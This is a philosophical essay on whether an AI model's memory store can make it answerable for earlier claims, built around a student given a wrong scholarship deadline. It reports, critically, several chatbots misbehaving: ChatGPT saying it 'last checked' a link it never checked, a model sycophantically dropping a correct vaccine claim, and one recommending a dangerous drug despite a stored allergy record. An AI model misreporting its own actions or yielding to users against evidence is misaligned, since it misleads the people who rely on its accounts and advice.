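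An entry that begins "The assistant told the user" lets the model attribute the date correctly. But the model relies on that label, and it would rely on a forged one in the same way. It may even accept a statement as its own without a label. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, describe a conversation with Microsoft Copilot from October 2024. The user began by complaining that an answer from "the other day" had been wrong and had cost $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, asked what the topic was, and offered to get the information right "this time". It accepted the earlier answer as its own, although nothing in the conversation showed what that answer was.

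Magnus and colleagues see a deeper difference between a chatbot and a person who relies on a diary, though both read labels. When you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. They argue that a chatbot produces the word "I" because its training text is full of it, and that it lacks the self-awareness needed to have beliefs about itself. If so, a chatbot that says "I said 15 March" may be accurate, but it never recognizes the earlier statement as its own.

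The student can get her correction without settling this, because the assistant only has to connect the right claim with the right speaker, and a reliable label would be enough for that. It's less clear which speaker the label refers to. Suppose the company replaces the model on Wednesday, and on Friday the new model, which has different weights, reads Monday's entry and replies in the first person. If "the assistant" means the model, the new one has inherited another model's claim, as Gemini does when a user imports a chat from ChatGPT. If it means the product the student uses, the claim is still its own. She would naturally think of it as the product, but a product is a service that a company runs, so this reading already involves the company.

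### Otto's notebook

Perhaps a stored claim belongs to the assistant if the store works as the assistant's memory. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. They base this on four features of the way he uses it:

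| Condition | Otto's notebook | The assistant's memory store |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | He always has it, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Usually there, but not in an incognito chat or while memory is off |
| Ready access | He finds what he needs without difficulty | Immediate for text already in the input, less dependable when the model has to search |
| Automatic endorsement | He accepts what he reads | Probably, since the model often has nothing to check an entry against |
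| Past endorsement | He accepted the information earlier, and wrote it down for that reason | Doubtful, since the user or background software may have written it |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary for belief. Past endorsement matters more for a commitment, because an entry that the speaker never accepted in any way may be someone else's words. An accurate entry about Monday's answer would best meet this condition, since it would exist because the assistant had given the date.

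Whether the model endorsed the date on Monday depends on whether it has anything like beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which Marks and Tegmark studied two Llama language models and found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement in the input was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that advanced chatbots probably have internal states that are at least somewhat like beliefs. This gives some support to the idea that a model could endorse an answer while producing it, but it doesn't show that a model endorses the same answer when reading it in a memory entry on Friday.

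Automatically endorsing a recorded entry works when looking up a museum's address, but not when answering a complaint. On Friday the assistant should accept that it said 15 March but doubt that the date is right. It should also be wary of any entry the student could have written herself.

Today's memory stores are mostly about the student, and she can edit them, so they look more like her notebook than the assistant's. The assistant can read from them without remembering the events they describe, just as a secretary can read out an employer's diary without remembering the employer's holidays.

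Meeting all four conditions would show only that the store is part of the assistant's memory, not that the assistant is answerable for what it says. Otto was answerable before he owned a notebook, because he could already make a promise, break it and deserve reproach. The notebook only helps him answer for what he says.

### Defending a claim over time

With the right entry in its input, the assistant can offer a defence of Monday's date. Erdal (2025) studied how reliable such defences are in a master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*. The thesis identifies 24 conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, in which users pursued an obvious error over several turns. In one, a user wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop and kept getting wrong links. After the complaint that gave the thesis its title, ChatGPT apologised and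 suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked.

Erdal uses the term "performative accountability" for exchanges in which the user treats the chatbot as someone who can explain an error, and the chatbot produces text that fits that role, although the model has no memory of why it generated the earlier reply. A commitment record wouldn't supply that memory, because it would contain the assistant's words and not the computation that produced them.

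But a speaker who must justify a claim must give good grounds for it, and the official notice would support the date however the model arrived at it on Monday. The assistant can therefore do what Brandom asks of a speaker, even though it can't explain how it arrived at the date.

A system that is answerable to its record also has to stand firm against bad challenges. *The Narrative Continuity Test* gives an invented example in which a model correctly states that vaccines do not cause autism. Three turns later the user disagrees without offering new evidence, and the model replies, "You may be right". This illustrates sycophancy, the well-known tendency of models to agree with their users. If the student insisted on a wrong date, a sycophantic assistant with a perfect record could quote its own correct answer and then abandon it. That would look like a retraction, but it would show that the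 original answer was never much of a commitment.

The test itself is a proposal for deciding whether an AI system remains the same interlocutor over time. It has five parts:

- **Situated memory:** the system keeps important facts, places them in time and brings them up when they matter. A user who mentions a food allergy in one session shouldn't have to repeat it when planning meals four sessions later.
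- **Goal persistence:** aims such as accuracy and safety take priority over pleasing the user.
- **Autonomous self-correction:** the system notices when it contradicts its earlier commitments, and its corrections last.
- **Stylistic and semantic stability:** it changes its positions openly and gives reasons.
- **Persona and role continuity:** it keeps to its declared role unless it announces a change.

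Storage helps most with the first of these and much less with the rest. In another invented example, a model has a record that the user has favism, an inherited condition that makes some drugs dangerous. It suggests aspirin, the user objects, and it then suggests an antibiotic that carries the same kind of warning. Neither the stored record nor the user's reminder changed how the model chose the next drug.

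The proposal calls this pattern "theatrical memory" and compares it to Korsakoff syndrome, a disorder in which patients may talk fluently while failing to retain new experiences, and may fill the gaps with plausible stories. It argues that larger models and longer context windows won't solve the problem, because a stateless model has nothing lasting that could hold memory, goals and self-correction together.

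This is a useful list of what a reliable adviser does, and it shows how much is left unstated in the claim that the assistant "can" defend or correct what it said. The argument about architecture is weaker, because every item on the list describes behaviour that a product might produce by combining a stateless model with a good memory store, a scheduler and automatic checks. The proposal sets no thresholds and reports no measurements that would rule this out.

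A speaker can probably be answerable for what it said without being a single continuing individual. A university admissions office can answer in June for a letter it sent in January, even if everyone who worked there has left, because it has files, rules and people with the authority to speak for it.

### Could a record make lost trust count?

Reliably retrieving, recognising and correcting its claims may not be enough to make an assistant answerable for them. Butlin and Viebahn think that assertion takes something more. They require that the speaker's outputs have a descriptive function and that those who deal with the speaker be able to impose sanctions on it.

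An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to be true or informative, as a clock is supposed to show the right time even when it has stopped. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and at that stage its outputs are only supposed to be likely continuations. They may then train it further for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning. Butlin and Viebahn accept that fine-tuning for correctness, or for agreement with sources, may give the model's outputs a descriptive function. Monday's answer could therefore meet this requirement even though it was wrong.

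The sanction requirement comes from Butlin and Viebahn's view of assertion as a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne explain that it involves three conditions: people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. To show why the loss has to be bad, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but they haven't sanctioned it.

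On their view, a chatbot is in the same position. Users can learn how reliable it is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. But a bad reputation can't harm it, because it has no interests. They suggest that to have interests, it would probably need to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

A memory store might seem to change this by keeping a record of the student's lost trust. Suppose that after Friday's exchange it contains the line "The user found the assistant's date wrong and no longer accepts dates without a source." In every later session the assistant would have to earn her confidence again, much as an adviser does after a mistake. This would improve on training in one respect, because the sanction is supposed to come from the people the speaker deals with, and the raters whose judgements shape a model are usually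 strangers to the student.

The objection that she can erase the line is weaker than it sounds, because people who have been let down can normally forgive. If she deletes the line just to tidy her settings, she will still remember Friday and keep checking dates, but the assistant will stop responding to her distrust. That part of the sanction therefore lasts only as long as she keeps the line.

The line also affects only one account. If the assistant gave the same wrong date to a thousand applicants, the other 999 would be using an assistant with no record of the mistake. A man who misleads a friend may also lose only that friend's confidence, but he carries that loss into his other conversations. The model that serves the student also serves other users, and her complaint has no effect on their sessions.

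The objection that changed text may not harm the system is much harder to answer. The new line changes the assistant's later replies, just as the button changes the thermometer's later readings. A developer could add an instruction to value the user's trust above all else, and the assistant might then write as though losing that trust were a disaster. This would give no new reason to think that anything had gone badly for the system. Later work repeats the point. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that reducing our trust in an unreliable model doesn't amount to sanctioning it, and Schlangen (2025), in slides for a keynote talk, holds that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences.

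Williams and Bayne respond that there are cases between asserting and not asserting. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day comes close to asserting, but she may only partly understand the word, and losing credibility isn't clearly bad for her. They call her a "proto-asserter" and also use the term for chatbots, which have some features of an asserter fully, some partly and some perhaps not at all. The thermometer doesn't qualify, because it can't defend its readings, switch between stating and joking, or understand what it displays.

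On this graded view, a commitment record would bring a chatbot somewhat closer to full assertion, because the chatbot could stand by or retract claims from earlier sessions. But the comparison with toddlers doesn't help the student much. Adults correct a toddler's mistakes, but they don't hold her a week later to what she said about the zoo, and they ask a parent if the answer matters.

A bolder response is to change the theory of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever sort existing theories by whether they define assertion through its norms, effects, causes or commitments. They suspect that these theories are modelled too closely on human beings and that a more abstract one would fit machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither supply the new theory nor show that it would be better than the old ones. Without that, removing the need for a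 sanction from the definition seems to avoid the argument by changing what "assertion" means.

### Chatbot apologies

The assistant might add "I'm sorry" on Friday. Magnus and colleagues argue that the assistant can't mean it. They start from philosopher Nick Smith's account of a "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve typical features. These include the apologiser getting the facts right, having the standing to accept blame, committing to reform, and feeling appropriate emotions such as guilt. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold is at the opposite extreme. Magnus and colleagues put chatbot apologies near the recording, even when the wording refers to the user's exact complaint.

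Smith treats his list as an ideal, so missing features don't prove that an apology is fake. Magnus and colleagues therefore argue separately that chatbots aren't moral agents. In their view, an apology repairs a relationship between two parties who recognise each other as responsible, and only someone who can intentionally change their conduct can make one. Better memory wouldn't change their conclusion, because improved performance after an apology "does not indicate a change of heart".

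Magnus and colleagues also consider whether users could treat a chatbot's apology as useful make-believe, which is how Mallory (2023) explains talk with chatbots in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. We might pretend that the assistant asserted a date, much as people use the figure of Orion to find a part of the sky. That pretence helps because it directs us to a real deadline, whereas a pretended apology directs us only to the chatbot's imagined remorse. Magnus and colleagues make an exception for a system that apologised more for serious errors and refused to apologise when it had made none, because its apologies would carry information.

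A commitment record could help with this. Before apologising, the assistant could check whether it had given the date, and it could then describe the error accurately. Future sessions would show whether its promise to "check the site next time" was credible. None of this would make the assistant feel guilty, but the student may not need it to, since she can accept a clear retraction from someone who isn't sorry.

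### The company as the speaker

If the assistant can't answer for its claims, perhaps the company can. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that machines speak on behalf of others, as an eight-year-old does when her father sends her to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request. In a passage that Löhr quotes, responsibility for artificial speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". Mitchell Green and Jan Michel took a similar view in 2022, using the example of a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines.

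One view is that a chatbot's commitment record is a record of the company's commitments. This is the usual way to make sense of an order placed through a shopping assistant, and it fits the ruling against Air Canada. On this view, the company is answerable whether or not the model has beliefs or interests, because the company can be sued, pay damages, and lose customers.

The idea that a chatbot passes on someone else's assertion fits the student's case less well. Williams and Bayne point out that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no obvious principal, meaning a person or organisation whose assertion it passes on. Nobody at the company has a view about when this scholarship closes. They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out a prepared script only passes on another person's assertion, but a chatbot composes its own sentences. A spokesperson who chooses her own words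 does make assertions, about what her employer thinks, and people can sanction her if she gets it wrong. If chatbots resemble spokespeople, all the original questions about them remain unanswered.

Löhr argues that the result is a "speech act responsibility gap". He imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that adapts to its owner and comes with a warning that this may take a year. The owner tells it to switch on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong. In Löhr's view, Amazon is responsible for purchases made through the device, for racist remarks, and for a product that never improves, but not for each mistake the device makes while adapting, because Amazon could neither predict nor control it. Yet the device had replied "Ok, sure!" to the owner, and somebody ought to owe him an explanation.

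Löhr thinks this leaves two options. We can broaden our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots, or we can conclude that they don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do. He prefers to broaden the notion of responsibility.

His example works best for a device that learns in ways its maker can't follow. The student's assistant is different, because using it doesn't change the model's weights. If it adapts to her, it does so through a memory store that the company designed and can inspect. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to broadly foreseeable harm. Companies can update their products and monitor their use, even though they don't fully control the output.

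That argument concerns harms such as suicide, not who owes a particular student the grounds for a date. Löhr can accept it and still say that she has no one to complain to. But the company can look up the deadline and correct the date without knowing why the model produced 15 March. An Air Canada employee did something similar for Jake Moffatt without having taken part in his conversation with the chatbot. If companies routinely did this, much of the gap would close in practice.

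Someone is answerable for a chatbot's record only if they accept that role. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify beliefs or actions only where people take responsibility for them. They also warn against blaming individuals for claims they never made. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) distinguishes this responsibility from evidence. A certificate attached to an AI system's claim would give people grounds they could contest, but it wouldn't make anyone responsible for the claim, and accepting responsibility wouldn't supply the grounds. A record of a chatbot's commitments doesn't make anyone responsible for them either, as Liang found when he sued over a chatbot's promise of compensation.

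### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about whose statement it was. If the speaker is the product, Friday's "I was wrong" can be a retraction, even if it comes from a new model. The Narrative Continuity Test would require the retraction to come from something that had remained the same interlocutor since Monday. If the speaker is the company, the assistant can retract the date only if it has authority to withdraw what the company said. Better labels in the memory store can't resolve this disagreement, because the label "the assistant" is compatible with each view but means something different under each.

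They also disagree about whether a loss of credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn say it must. Williams and Bayne treat this as one feature among several, and those who hold the company responsible look for damage to the company's finances and reputation. Evidence that a model was conscious or cared about something would bear directly on whether losing credibility is bad for it, but a longer or more accurate record would not.

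Whether responding correctly is enough depends partly on when the student finds out about the mistake. If she finds out on Friday, before applications close on 1 March, she needs the right date, the grounds for it and a clear statement that the old one was wrong. The assistant can give her all of this, and it is hard to see how she would benefit if it also had something to lose. If she finds out on 2 March, the same reply leaves her without a scholarship. Being answerable includes making up for the harm, and a chatbot has no money to pay her and no authority to reopen applications. The argument that memory is enough therefore fails at its fourth step, because retrieving, recognising and correcting a claim can be enough to answer for it only when the speaker owes nothing more than a correction.
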